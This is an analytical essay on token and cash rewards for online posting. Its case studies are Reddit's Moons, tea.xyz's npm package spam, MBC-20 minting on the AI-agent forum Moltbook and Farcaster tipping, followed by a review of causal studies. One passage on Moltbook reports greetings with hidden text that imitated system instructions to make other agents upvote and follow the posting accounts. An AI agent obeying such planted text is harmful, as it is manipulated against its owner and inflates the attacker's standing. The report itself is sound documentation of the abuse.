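The three exclusions are the best evidence of deliberate cheating. CCIP-016 concerned a network of accounts, and members approved it soon after a period in mid-2021 when about 33 karma earned a dollar's worth of Moons. The conduct behind CCIP-018 may have been a side effect of the forum's rules. Members could avoid the cap of 15,000 karma per user by splitting their posts between two accounts, which gave the most prolific members a reason to open a second one.

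The forum held no further votes on exclusions between October 2021 and the end of the scheme. This may be because farming declined, moderators dealt with cheats without a vote, or cheats became harder to spot. The forum implemented most of these measures, but nobody seems to have published figures on spam or fake accounts before and after any of them.

Some rules probably had conflicting effects. Doubling the weight of comments rewarded discussion, but it also doubled the tokens earned by a one-line joke. Members later tried and failed to remove the bonus from comments on comedy posts. They also rejected a proposal to stop negative scores from counting double. In May 2023 a proposal to amend the comment rule because of "systemic downvoting" failed too. With a fixed pool of tokens, a member gains when other people's karma falls. A single downvote would gain them almost nothing, so downvoting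 for tokens makes sense only on a large scale, perhaps with software.

CCIP-030 tried to get users to keep their Moons instead of selling them. A member explained it to another crypto project in *How to encourage governance usage instead of Selling*. Users faced no penalty for selling up to a quarter of all the Moons they had ever earned. If they sold more, their later payouts shrank to as little as 10%, so someone who had sold everything and was due 1,000 Moons would get 100. Buying the Moons back restored the full payout.

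This cut earnings by 90% for a farm that sold all its tokens and kept using the same accounts. But the farm could avoid the cut by switching to new accounts, which had no sales on record. An honest member could not avoid it if they wanted to spend their earnings and keep their old username.

Members' votes counted in proportion to their Moons, which let large holders outvote the majority. In September 2023, 755 people supported a change to the limits on front-page topics and 587 opposed it. The supporters had 4.1 million Moons and the opponents 5.1 million, so the proposal lost. It also fell short of the minimum turnout.

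### Why Reddit closed the scheme

Reddit announced the end of Community Points on 17 October 2023. In a statement quoted in Blockworks' *Reddit to end Ethereum-based Community Points*, the company blamed uncertain regulation and said there was "no path to scale it broadly across the platform". A spokesperson gave similar reasons in Slashdot's *Reddit is Killing Blockchain-Based Community Points*, adding that the scheme took too many resources to justify. Fortune (2024) found the decision unsurprising for a company about to go public.

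Reddit didn't mention farming in these statements. It would have had little reason to publicize the problem, but the closure still isn't evidence that farming had ruined the forums.

Another explanation comes from *Dark Side of the $MOON* by Galbi, who runs a company called VSC and argues that Reddit never created enough demand for the tokens, so recipients had nothing to decide except when to sell. This slightly overstates the problem for Moons, since advertisers bought them and CCIP-030 gave members a reason to keep them. But the general point holds, because the forum kept issuing Moons every month whether or not demand grew.

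Reddit told the moderators of r/CryptoCurrency that it was ending Community Points about an hour before it told everyone else. CryptoSlate's *Reddit moderators removed on suspicions of insider trading during Community Points shutdown* reports that users accused three of them of selling their Moons in that hour, and that moderators lost their positions over the suspicion. The accusations are unproven. Moderators as a group had received 10% of every payout, so the argument that people look after what they own implies that they had more reason than most to protect the forum. If the accusations are true, owning Moons also gave them a reason to sell before ordinary members heard the news.

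Moons continued after the scheme ended. Reddit gave up control of the software that governs them, and 98,000 Moons from the community's reserve disappeared permanently in the handover, according to The Block's *Reddit relinquishes control of r/cryptocurrency subreddit's Moons token contract*. In May 2024 members voted to scrap ten of their old karma rules, including double weight for comments and the penalty for selling. A month later they voted to start paying Moons again. Only about 100 people voted in each of the February 2024 polls, compared with about 1,300 in the September 2023 poll on front-page topics. Voting had moved to another website, and the inconvenience may explain some of the drop.

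### Cash on the same site

Reddit launched its Contributor Program three weeks before it announced the end of Community Points. The program pays posters up to $1 in cash for each gold award. Readers buy the gold, at prices from $1.99 for one to $49 for 25 (Peters, *Reddit is going to let you turn gold into money*). Farms therefore can't profit by rewarding themselves. A farm that bought 25 gold for its own posts would spend $49 and get back at most $25, a loss that vote rings on Steemit didn't face.

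The eligibility rules are also stricter. Contributors must meet the age, country, karma and gold requirements and have an account in good standing. Posts with sexual content or graphic violence don't count, nor do posts on a user's own profile. Reddit told Peters that it would check people's identities, limit how much gold anyone could buy, and have its staff audit the program.

A farm could still use fake votes to put a post in front of real readers, who might then buy gold for it. ZDNET's *You can earn real money on Reddit now. Here's how* raised the question of what karma-farming accounts would do, and Peters worried that people would trust posts less if the writers might be after money. Both pieces were written at the launch, before any effects could be observed.

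The program isn't a useful second test because paying cash wasn't its only difference from Community Points. It also drew its money from a different source, checked identities and covered far more forums. If it attracted fewer farms, any of these differences could be the reason. Reddit's defences have changed too. In September 2026, for example, the company stopped recommending posts from accounts that had been asked to prove they were human and hadn't done so, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026).

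The karma threshold makes it possible to test for farming while avoiding some of these problems. If people farm karma to qualify, unusually many accounts should have just over 100 karma, and this excess should be larger in countries where the program operates than elsewhere. Reddit has the data to check this but doesn't appear to have published a result.

### What a controlled comparison would need

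Cryptocurrency booms make it hard to isolate the effect of Moons on posting. A boom can raise the price of Moons and also bring in newcomers, who would add posts even if nobody paid them. *From HODL to MOON* (2023) covers 130.8 million posts and comments in 122 cryptocurrency communities on Reddit and compares activity with the price of Bitcoin. r/CryptoCurrency was the busiest of the large forums and drove a peak in posting between 2021 and 2022, while it was paying Moons. The study doesn't separate the effect of Moons from that of the boom.

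The forum also had trouble with organised accounts long before Moons. In March 2018 its moderators said Reddit had banned more than 800 manipulators' accounts in a single day, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s biggest cryptocurrency forum is banning memes and shilling* (2018). Those groups wanted to move the prices of other currencies. The account network that members excluded in 2021 may have joined to earn Moons, or it may have had other customers and collected Moons as a bonus.

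No published study seems to have compared the forums that had tokens with similar forums that didn't. The usual method would be difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If posts rose by 80% in r/CryptoCurrency and by 50% in cryptocurrency forums without tokens, a researcher would attribute the extra 30 percentage points to Moons. This works only if the forums would otherwise have grown at the same rate, so the researcher would have to show that they grew at similar rates before May 2020.

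September 2020 is probably the best moment to study. Members had been earning Moons since May, but most learned only then that they could sell them. A change in posting at that point would show the effect of being able to sell Moons, not just of earning them. The window is short because members doubled the weight of comments that November.

Researchers could also study August 2023, when the exchange Kraken began trading both tokens. Galbi reports that Moons rose by about 40% and Bricks by 76%. Bricks are especially useful because people join a Fortnite forum to talk about the game, so a rise in Bitcoin's price is less likely to draw them in. Researchers could compare r/FortNiteBR with other gaming forums in the weeks around the listing, but they would have to allow for publicity, which could attract visitors who had never heard of Bricks.

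For either study, outsiders could count posts and have people rate a sample without telling them which forum each post came from. Counting Sybil accounts would require Reddit's help, because the company holds the evidence that links them, such as shared devices and voting records.

Reddit could also have run a randomised experiment, as researchers did on the site for *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2021). They anonymously gave Reddit's Gold Award to posts by 905 randomly chosen users over two months. The award led people to post more often and at greater length, especially if they were new, and to stick more closely to what they had done before. Reddit could have tested tokens in a similar way by giving some randomly chosen members Moons they could sell and others Moons they could only spend on Reddit. But a farm with accounts in both groups might have moved its work to the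 accounts with sellable Moons. To avoid this, researchers would have needed to assign whole forums at random, and Reddit never gave tokens to enough forums for that.

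## What happens when software can collect the tokens itself?

On Steemit and Reddit, a post earned tokens only if somebody voted for it. Two later schemes needed no voters, so software could produce what earned the reward without anyone having to read it. tea.xyz promised tokens to programmers based on how much other software relied on theirs. On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, outside developers gave tokens to any agent that posted a certain line of text.

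### How tea.xyz ranked software

Programmers build on packages, which are pieces of code that other people share on public registries. Each package lists the other packages it needs, called its dependencies. One registry, npm, held nearly 3.9 million packages in March 2025. Max Howell, who created the software installer Homebrew, started a project called tea to pay the people who write packages, many of whom earn nothing from them.

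*Spilling the Tea* (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2025) describes how the scheme works. A developer registers a package on tea's website and adds a small file called tea.yaml to it. Every day, tea distributes tokens in proportion to a score called teaRank. The exact formula is secret, but tea has said that the score uses a logarithmic scale and is based mainly on how many other packages depend on the registered one, directly or through other packages.

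A package that thousands of others need is probably useful, so the number of packages that depend on it is a reasonable measure of importance until people are paid to raise it. That number is very easy to fake because, as *what happened to tea* (2026) points out, registering a package name is free and declaring a dependency takes one line.

The logarithmic scale may have made matters worse, because it rewards spreading effort over many packages, whereas Steem's squared rule rewarded piling votes onto one post. Suppose a package's score is the base-10 logarithm of one plus the number of packages that need it. A package that a million others need scores 6. If a farm publishes 1,000 empty packages, each listing the other 999 as dependencies, each scores 3. Together they score 3,000 and earn 500 times as much as the widely needed package. The real formula has defences that this example leaves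 out.

### The flood on npm

In February 2024, tea opened a trial in which people earned points that would turn into tokens when the full system launched. It reported nearly 200,000 sign-ups in the first week. Some participants tried to claim other people's projects on GitHub, a site where programmers develop code together, by proposing to add tea.yaml files to them. Howell called these proposals "disgusting and counter productive" and promised to change the system. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *teaxyz causes open source software spam problems again*, people then began publishing masses of empty packages.

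The security company Phylum received about 1,500 npm packages each business day at the start of 2024. On 8 April it counted more than 48,000, according to Veracode's *The Great npm Garbage Patch*. Phylum checked 900 of the 890,000 packages added since February and judged about 70% of the sample to be spam, as heise online's *Open Source* reported. One package had more than 99,000 others depending on it, most of them with random-looking names.

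That same month, Sonatype's *devs flood npm with 10000 packages to reward themselves with tea tokens* traced 13,995 packages to one developer with several accounts and about 1,000 more to another. The first developer's packages contained a little copied code and depended on one another. Sonatype couldn't tell what they were for until a researcher noticed the tea.yaml files. The developer said the aim was to get a package to the top of search results, and that it had earned no tea rewards.

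Spammers did not need a text-generating model to publish packages automatically. According to Veracode's *Digital Detritus*, Phylum found a script that rotated through multiple npm login keys and hid where the packages were coming from. Wyss and colleagues found another script inside a spam package. It made up a name from random words, published a package under that name and could repeat the process.

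For a fuller count, Wyss and colleagues examined a copy of the whole registry from March 2025. They treated a package as likely spam if it met three conditions:

- Its author created it in 2024 or later.
- It had no more than 350 downloads a week, which is npm's upper estimate of what bots alone produce.
- It contained a tea.yaml file or depended on a package already classed as spam.

A second pass through the same authors' other packages brought the total to 207,101 likely spam packages from 5,442 accounts. These included 98.6% of all the packages registered to earn tokens. Removing the likely spam packages from the data removed nearly all the spike in new packages in early 2024, which suggests that the conditions worked well.

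Groups of accounts whose packages depended on one another produced 88.3% of the spam. One group had 157 accounts and 38,064 packages. The researchers think many were Sybil accounts, although separate farmers who used each other's packages would have looked the same.

Amazon's security researchers began looking for such packages with a new detection rule on 24 October 2025. They searched for tea.yaml files, near-empty or copied code, predictable names and packages that depended on one another in a circle. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reports that they had found more than 150,000 by 12 November. Earlier reports on the same campaign had counted about 80,000 from 18 accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*.

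Comparing AWS's total with the 15,000 packages of April 2024 can't establish the exponential growth that AWS describes, because each number covers only what one company happened to find, and the two companies used different methods. Wyss and colleagues had already counted 207,101 packages eight months before Amazon finished, many of them from early 2024, so the spam was much larger than 15,000 packages almost from the start. It also came in waves, including one in July 2024 that Gooding (2024) describes in *Massive Automated Spam Campaign Abuses GitHub to Flood npm Registry*. Burckhardt (2025), in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, treats the November 2025 packages as a continuation of the spam that the security company Socket had tracked for nearly two years.

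### Who paid for it, and what tea changed

Most of the packages did nothing harmful when installed, but npm had to store and deliver them, security companies had to scan them, and programmers had more junk to search through. RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, updated its index late while its staff cleared out empty packages, according to Socket's *tea xyz spam plagues npm and rubygems package registries*.

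In March 2025, 93.8% of the spam packages that Wyss and colleagues identified were still on npm. When publishing is free and removal is rare, even a small chance of payment can make farming worthwhile. Nobody has published how much the farms earned, and during the trial the reward was points that might later become tokens.

tea's documentation describes two defences. One limits how much of its influence a package can pass on and divides that amount equally among its dependencies. In the example above, each empty package would have to split a limited amount 999 ways. A farm could respond by publishing more packages. The other defence tracks how fast the network of packages that need a registered one is growing. Wyss and colleagues point out that a patient farm could add packages slowly enough to look natural. They suggest that tea also check downloads and the code itself, and report spam to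 the registries.

That last suggestion matters because detecting a farm and refusing to pay it protects tea's tokens but leaves the farm's packages on npm. Farms will stop publishing packages only if they learn that they won't be paid for them.

There is unusually good evidence that tea caused much of the jump from 1,500 packages a day to 48,000, even though the figures are only a before-and-after comparison. The timing fits, and the tea.yaml files link packages to the wallets that would receive the tokens. The motive behind a forum post that earns karma is seldom this clear.

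However, npm had spam before tea. People had already used software registries to store pirated films and plant links for search engines, according to Sonatype's *Crypto Enthusiasts Flood npm With More Than 281,000 Bogus Packages Overnight*. Phylum thought that automated spam on this scale, lasting for months, was new. Comparing npm with a registry that tea didn't cover would give a better estimate of tea's effect.

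The scheme also attracted few of the people it was meant for. Only seven of the roughly 16,300 npm packages with more than 100,000 downloads a week had registered.

### Paid by the post on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with topic forums, votes and karma, but AI agents are supposed to do the posting. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people posed as agents.

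Developers who didn't work for the site soon added a way to earn tokens there, called MBC-20. It works in four steps:

1. Someone posts a command that creates a token, giving its name, the total supply and how many tokens each claim can earn.
2. Agents "mint" the token, meaning that they claim some of the supply by posting another short command.
3. A program outside Moltbook reads the posts and records how many tokens each agent has.
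4. The agent's owner connects a wallet and moves the tokens to a blockchain called Base, where they can be traded.

floflo777's sample command in *MBC-20*, the protocol's code page, creates 21 million tokens and lets each post claim 100. Handing them all out would take 210,000 posts, and latecomers would get nothing, so agents have a reason to post quickly and often. Votes don't affect how many tokens a post earns. The developers' team received 0.5% of each trade through the protocol's trading pools, so it gained from heavy trading, while Moltbook had to store the posts.

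*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) draws on 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first two months. Token commands, mostly to mint, made up 62.8% of those posts, and 96% of the 371,221 posts on the busiest day, 9 February. Only 8.2% of token commands received a comment, compared with 61.3% of the other posts.

Token commands and conversation came mostly from different agents. Of the 172,738 agents that posted, 63.7% posted only token commands, 32.7% posted only conversation and 3.7% did both. About 43% of the total (73,750 agents) made their first post on 9 February, the day minting peaked. That is strong evidence that the tokens attracted accounts as well as posts, since it is hard to see another reason for so many to arrive that day.

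It provides much less evidence about whether tokens make conversation worse. A token command looks like a line of computer code, so readers can recognise it at once and sites can filter it out, whereas farmed karma posts work only if people mistake them for sincere ones. If anything, agents that both minted tokens and held conversations moved towards conversation. Among those active for at least a week, 59.1% devoted a larger share of their posts to conversation in the second half of their time on the site, and 19.0% devoted a smaller share. Ayan suggests that their owners may have given them new instructions, perhaps because minting had become less profitable.

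Minting floods can happen without a discussion site or AI. MBC-20 copies a method that people first used on Bitcoin and later on other blockchains. At their peak, messages of this kind made up nearly 90% of transactions on some blockchains, and over 99% of those messages were for minting, according to *There Will Be Spam* (2026).

### Why counts of Moltbook's spam disagree

Other researchers have published much lower figures than Ayan's. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) removed forums devoted to minting and forums with hardly any comments. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports how many posts were flagged as spam. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, searched for very short posts and words such as "mint" and "token".

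| Study | Posts collected | What the study counted | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayan | 2.19 million, to 29 March | Token commands | 62.8% |
| *Do AI Agents Gossip?* | 2.13 million, to 16 March | Posts in minting forums or forums with few comments | 21.1% |
| *Form Without Function* | 1.31 million, to 9 March | Posts with a spam flag | 10.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | 293,197, to 16 February | Posts matching spam keywords and length limits | 18.6% |

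The first two studies cover nearly the same posts, but their figures differ because one study removed whole forums. That method left in more than 900,000 token commands from "general", Moltbook's largest forum, where they made up 66% of the 1.39 million posts. Ayan's figure is the best guide to minting because it comes from the text of each post.

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure how Moltbook responded. They collected posts on 9 and 16 February and found that 57,093 from the first collection were missing from the second. They concluded that the site had deleted these posts, 86.8% of which matched their spam keywords. But their total for 9 February was 57,113 posts, less than a sixth of Ayan's. They took their first collection that same day, so they probably missed many posts. The crawl for *Do AI Agents Gossip?* still found 2.13 million posts, so Moltbook may have hidden some of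 the missing ones temporarily instead of deleting them.

The average number of comments on a non-spam post fell from 31.7 before the minting wave to 8.3 during it and 1.7 afterwards. This is weak evidence that token spam drove conversation away, because the first figure is inflated by 5 February, when a few accounts flooded the site with comments. The newest posts also had less time to collect comments, and the excitement of the launch was fading.

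### Farming without tokens, and the people behind the agents

Moltbook had plenty of spam that wasn't rewarded with tokens. On 31 January, two accounts published 5,295 posts offering "Karma for Karma", 4,999 of them within one minute, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026) by the security company 10a Labs. The same accounts published 1,884 friendly greetings with hidden text that imitated system instructions and tried to make other agents upvote and follow the accounts. Moltbook's agents could therefore both farm karma and be tricked into supplying it. The site had no test to keep out simple scripts at the time, but introduced one within days.

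The comment flood of 5 February came from four accounts, which wrote 32.4% of all the comments collected for *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four. Nobody has identified a payment behind the flood or the karma posts.

Karma was harder to earn than tokens. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of Moltbook posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. Most posts received almost no upvotes, whereas every valid minting command earned the same number of tokens until the supply ran out. In a small sample of 3,050 posts, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's number of followers was more closely related to its karma (a correlation of 0.43) than to how often it posted (0.25), as they report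 in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*. Minting only required posting in bulk, which seems to have been a poor way to gain an audience.

Far fewer people are involved than agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time, an average of 88 each, Li reports. This makes it hard to tell how many people were behind the 136 agent names that, according to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), posted an identical minting command 2,411 times. The paper calls this coordinated manipulation, but everyone who mints the same token in the same amount has to post the same command, so the repetition alone doesn't show that one party ran all 136.

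Li also tried to work out which agents acted on their own. Agents normally wake on a timer, so steady gaps between posts suggest automation and uneven gaps suggest that a person stepped in. Among agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked automatic, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li tested this against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. The percentages are uncertain because Li gives conflicting accounts of whether human-influenced or automatic agents returned first, and because an unreliable computer could also cause uneven gaps.

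No similar token-free site for agents is available for comparison. The closest is Digg, which opened its beta the same month and filled with bots even though it had no token. But Digg was built for people and didn't welcome agents.

Meta later bought Moltbook, according to Ting and colleagues. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October 2026, reports more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. Ayan had found 175,036 agents by the end of March. If the two counts are comparable, the number of posts nearly doubled after March while hardly any new agents joined.

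## What do causal studies find about paying for posts?

Paying people in tokens or cash usually gets them to post more, and awards with no monetary value often do too. The effect on quality is less clear, partly because researchers often measure quality by counting likes.

Junk packages flooded npm, and minting commands Moltbook, soon after somebody offered tokens for them, but neither case had a comparison group. Some researchers have compared rewarded users with similar unrewarded ones, or given out rewards at random. As Paridar, Ameri and Honka (2023) point out, most studies test only one type of reward, so it's hard to rank tokens, cash and recognition.

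### Matching users on Farcaster

Farcaster is a social network that works much like X. It has no token of its own, but anyone can reward its users with any token, so several schemes have run side by side. For *Beyond Single-Tokenomics*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected data on 574,829 users with wallets, 64% of the network's accounts, up to April 2025. They studied five tokens, which reached users in three ways:

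- **Tips:** users sent one another DEGEN, MOXIE, HIGHER, TN100X or USDC. The price of USDC stays close to one dollar, while the other four go up and down.
- **Developers' schemes:** the outside developers of DEGEN and MOXIE gave them out under their own rules.
- **Farcaster's own reward:** the company paid its top-ranked users between $1 and $300 a week in USDC.

Keen users post a lot and also receive more tokens, so simply comparing users who got tokens with those who didn't would make any reward look effective. Yang and colleagues dealt with this in two steps.

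The researchers first matched each person who received a token with someone who hadn't but whose account was about as old and who had recently posted, replied, liked and followed about as much. They left out anyone without a close match. The full data covered 574,829 users, but only 2,257 to 16,817 pairs remained, depending on the reward.

They then used difference-in-differences, which could also have been used to compare Reddit's forums with and without tokens. They compared how much each group's activity changed between the four weeks before the first reward and the four weeks after it.

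A pre-trend test checks whether posting by rewarded and unrewarded users followed the same trend before the rewards began. If rewarded users were already posting more each week, their extra posts may have earned them the reward, rather than the reward causing the extra posts.

Yang and colleagues made 81 comparisons, covering nine kinds of activity after each of the eight rewards and after linking a wallet. Twelve failed the pre-trend test. Another six passed only because the researchers tolerated a difference in one of the four earlier weeks. The test also can't rule out causes missing from the data, such as a user's plan to promote a new project.

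### More posts, more likes, fewer reposts

Posting rose after four of the eight rewards: tips in DEGEN, HIGHER and MOXIE, and the DEGEN developers' scheme. It also rose after the MOXIE scheme, but that comparison failed the pre-trend test. Tips in TN100X and both kinds of USDC payment made no clear difference.

The evidence is weaker than a count of four suggests. The results for HIGHER tips and the DEGEN scheme passed the pre-trend test only because the researchers allowed some tolerance. The results for DEGEN and MOXIE tips met only the loosest standard of statistical significance. If rewards had no effect, about four of 81 comparisons would meet that standard by chance.

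The HIGHER result is also hard to explain by money, because 80% of the recipients got less than five cents. Two bots sent 92.4% of those tips, and they tipped people for things like replying to a post or entering a lottery, so people may have received tips in weeks when they were already active.

Yang and colleagues used likes and reposts to measure quality. Users received more likes after DEGEN tips and after Farcaster's own USDC reward, but not after the other six rewards. No type of tip increased the reposts they received, and the developers' schemes and the USDC reward reduced reposts. The researchers suggest that people who got the USDC reward turned to posts that get quick likes but that few readers want to share.

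Part of the fall in reposts may come from how the researchers calculated it. Their first results showed that tokens increased most kinds of activity. They then adjusted each estimate for the user's other activity, including activity after the reward. Suppose a reward adds 20 likes and two reposts to a user's total, but users with that many extra likes normally have five extra reposts. After the adjustment, the reward would appear to reduce reposts by three, although it actually increased them by two.

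A separate analysis avoids this problem because it adjusts only for earlier activity. It tests whether, among people who received a reward, those who received it more often changed more. People who received Farcaster's reward more often gained more likes and lost more reposts. The paper reports a gain of 74 likes and a loss of 30 reposts a week for each extra reward, but its formula uses the logarithm of the number of rewards. If that is the natural logarithm, twice as many rewards were associated with about 51 more likes and 21 fewer reposts a week. The reward may not have caused these changes, because Farcaster chose recipients by how much engagement they attracted, so people whose likes were already rising would have been paid more often.

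Likes are a poor measure of quality because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, they depend on how many followers someone has, when they post and what is in fashion. They are an even worse measure where likes can help someone earn money, because users then have a reason to trade them. People who got Farcaster's reward also gave more likes to others, perhaps in the hope of getting likes back, or just because they were spending more time on the site.

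People also got more replies to their posts after receiving DEGEN from the developers' scheme. But users nominated one another for that scheme by replying with messages such as "100 $DEGEN", so some of the extra replies may have been nominations rather than conversation.

Tokens with changing prices raised posting and USDC didn't, but the schemes also paid very different amounts. Half of the people in the DEGEN scheme received more than $111 in total, valued at the prices on the days they were paid, while the median for Farcaster's USDC reward was $1. A dollar-based scheme that paid $111 might have raised posting too.

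The study may also understate farming because the researchers, to avoid short-lived fads, included only tokens that stayed in use for at least six months. This left out FARTHER, whose developers ended its reward program in August 2024 because of excessive farming and selling.

### Changing prices on Steemit

*Token Incentives in a Volatile Crypto Market* (Chen, Fan and Liao, 2023) examines how swings in the token's price affected posts on Steemit. When the price swung more widely, people published more posts, but of lower quality. The researchers concluded that volatility helps a site grow in the short term but harms its users' creativity in the long term.

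This is some of the most direct evidence that tokens can do harm that cash wouldn't. However, it concerns unstable prices, not high ones. It also compares Steemit at different times when everyone could earn tokens, so it doesn't show what the site would have been like without them. News that makes the price swing could also bring in newcomers, who might write worse posts for reasons unrelated to their pay.

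Researchers disagree about whether a higher token price brings more posts. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which activity on Steemit jumped when the price of its token rose. But Subramanian and Rouxelin (2024), in *Do cryptocurrency rewards improve platform valuations?*, found that writers published more when the total value of rewards increased, but not in response to a higher price alone. Perhaps writers respond to what they earn, and most earned little at any price.

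A busy site may also attract investors who push up the price of its token. In *Which Came First, Price or Activity?*, Jeong, Jeong and Seo tried to separate this effect from the price's effect on activity by comparing STEEM's price with the site's number of daily users. None of these studies can show whether farming follows the price, because they count posts or users without separating farms from everyone else.

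### A survey about imaginary tokens

Survey researchers can assign rewards at random, which the Farcaster and Steemit researchers couldn't do. In June 2022, Alizadeh, Hoes and Gilardi asked roughly 1,500 Americans whether they would post each of 15 headlines about COVID-19 (*Tokenization of social media engagements*, 2023). Five were false, five were true and neutral, and five were true but strongly partisan.

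A fifth of the participants only answered the questions. The rest first read about an imagined future in which social networks gave users points for likes, shares, comments and views. Users could sell the points on a market where the price went up and down. Half of the participants who read this also read that they would lose half a point for posting misinformation or hate speech.

The prospect of rewards made people 9.1 percentage points more willing to share false headlines when there was no penalty, and 3.6 points more willing when there was one. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that penalties reduce the effect but don't eliminate it.

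That conclusion depends on which participants the researchers count. About 30% gave wrong answers when checked on whether they had understood the scenario. Without them, the increase under the penalty was only 2.1 points, too small to distinguish from no effect. The penalty was also mild. Some participants read that ten likes or other reactions would earn one point, so a false story with 20 likes would still have earned 1.5 points after the penalty.

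Reading about rewards increased people's willingness to share true headlines more than false ones. Averaged over everyone who read about rewards, willingness to share rose by 16 percentage points for neutral news, 14 for partisan news and 6 for false news. The rewards seem to have made people want to post more of everything. Readers would see more false stories, but these would not necessarily make up a larger proportion of what they saw.

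Nobody in the survey earned anything, and people who had just read a page about making money from posts could easily guess what the researchers expected. In the scenario, points also made users look more trustworthy and helped their posts reach more people. The experiment had no group that could earn points without being able to sell them, so it did not separate the appeal of a token from that of ordinary karma.

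### Tokens for open-source programmers

*Just Trading Opportunists?* (2026), which covers more than 10 million contributions to open-source blockchain projects between 2015 and 2025, reports one of the best results for tokens. The researchers began with 151 projects that had held airdrops and 51 that hadn't. Owners could sell their tokens, but the tokens also gave them votes on how to run the project.

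Because projects held their airdrops at different times, the researchers compared each group of projects with those that had no airdrop over the same period. The share of code changes from outsiders rose by about 13 percentage points on average over the five years after an airdrop. Over the first two years, it rose by 6.4 points, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

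The number of outside contributions rose along with their share, so the share did not grow only because projects' own developers wrote less. Most of the increase came from new people joining rather than existing contributors doing more. The estimate stayed close to 12 points when the researchers compared only projects of similar age, type and licence, but the smaller sample made it too uncertain to rule out chance.

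To look for farming, the researchers measured the share of outside contributors who stopped contributing in the following quarter. If people had contributed only to collect tokens, more of them should have left once the tokens arrived. Instead, the share leaving fell by about 13 percentage points, though this was not statistically significant at the usual level. With a broader comparison group, the fall was smaller and even less certain. Neither result suggests more farming, but a farm that kept contributing would not show up in this measure.

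The researchers also measured the backlog of outside proposals that project staff left unanswered or handled slowly, since a backlog might be a sign of poor quality. It shrank after airdrops, but the pre-trend test failed, with differences in eight of the 19 earlier quarters. The study therefore offers little evidence about whether the contributions got better or worse.

Tokens may have worked better here than on npm because the work was reviewed. Outsiders can't change these projects' code directly, and a regular developer has to review each change they propose. The researchers know of a few people who corrected typos in the hope of getting tokens, but these attempts were easy to spot. The tea scheme, by contrast, counted packages that anyone could publish without review.

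People may have contributed more because their votes gave them a say in the project's future, rather than because they could sell their tokens. This supports the argument that people look after what they own, but it doesn't show what tokens would do on a site where they are only a payment.

*Token Incentive and Blockchain Developer Contribution* examines how programmers respond when a pump-and-dump makes tokens less appealing as payment. In these schemes, traders push up a token's price and then sell to latecomers, who lose money when it collapses. Programmers contributed less often to the affected projects afterward, and their code was less original. This suggests that token rewards had encouraged useful work. But programmers might also leave because the scandal embarrassed the project, even if they had never cared about the tokens.

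### Cash for articles and reviews

In January 2011, Seeking Alpha, a site where investors write about stocks, began paying some authors $10 per 1,000 page views for articles they published nowhere else. *Monetary Incentive and Stock Opinions on Social Media* (Chen, Hu and Huang, 2019) compared 141 authors who went on to write only paid articles with 241 who wrote only unpaid ones, using data from two years before and two years after the change.

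The number of articles the paid authors wrote rose 68.8% relative to the unpaid authors' output. When the researchers matched authors by characteristics such as followers, occupation and time on the site, the increase was 43.2%. Both figures are approximations from a logarithmic scale, and exact conversion gives about 99% and 54%.

Much of the gap in these figures arose because unpaid authors wrote less over time and paid authors didn't slow down in the same way, so the figures don't mean that the typical author suddenly wrote much more. Authors also chose whether to join the scheme, and those who already planned to write a lot had more to gain from it. Matching can't account for plans that aren't recorded in the data.

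Chen, Hu and Huang measured quality by how well articles predicted share prices. They classed each article as optimistic or pessimistic by its share of negative words, then checked whether the stock did better or worse than those of similar companies over the next three months. This is a better test than counting likes because readers' reactions don't affect it. Payment made no significant difference to accuracy. But the articles were right only 51% of the time, close to chance, so there was little accuracy for payment to reduce.

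In other respects the scheme did well. Paid authors covered more companies and industries, and their articles were no shorter than before and drew more comments. More new authors joined each month, and over two-thirds of the newcomers wrote for pay. The site's editors reviewed every article before publication, which would have made it harder for a farm to publish junk in bulk.

In *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform*, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues studied a site that suddenly began paying for reviews, using Amazon as the comparison. After the change, reviews became more positive and their quality fell. The site gained new reviewers, but existing ones took part less.

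Existing reviewers' work did not get worse, so the fall in quality probably came from the newcomers. Newcomers joined while regulars wrote less, which fits the theory that payment crowds out people who used to contribute for other reasons. The same pattern would appear if farms had joined, but the researchers didn't test whether any of the newcomers were farms.

The way a site pays may explain why the two studies differ. Yu, Khern-am-nuai and Pinsonneault explain in *When Paying Off for Reviews Pays Off* that many sites pay the same for every review, and that researchers know less about schemes that pay more for better ones. Seeking Alpha paid by readership, so an article nobody opened earned nothing. The amount also matters. Qiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) warn in *Mitigating the Adverse Effect of Monetary Incentives on Voluntary Contributions Online* that small payments can weaken volunteers'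 own motivation and lead to worse contributions.

Payment also affects people differently. *Motivation of User-Generated Content Contribution* reports that in a Chinese review community, the effect depended on how socially connected members were. Jiang cites research on open-source programmers in which payment led them to put less effort into work that served the community, as the multitask theory predicts.

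Sites can offset some of the harm by appealing to more than money. Burtch, Hong and colleagues (2018) note that paying for reviews can make them short, uninformative and too favourable. *Social vs. Monetary Incentives in UGC Production* compares cash with information about what other people do (a social norm). Cash brought in more reviews, the norm brought in better ones, and combining them gave the best results for quantity and quality.

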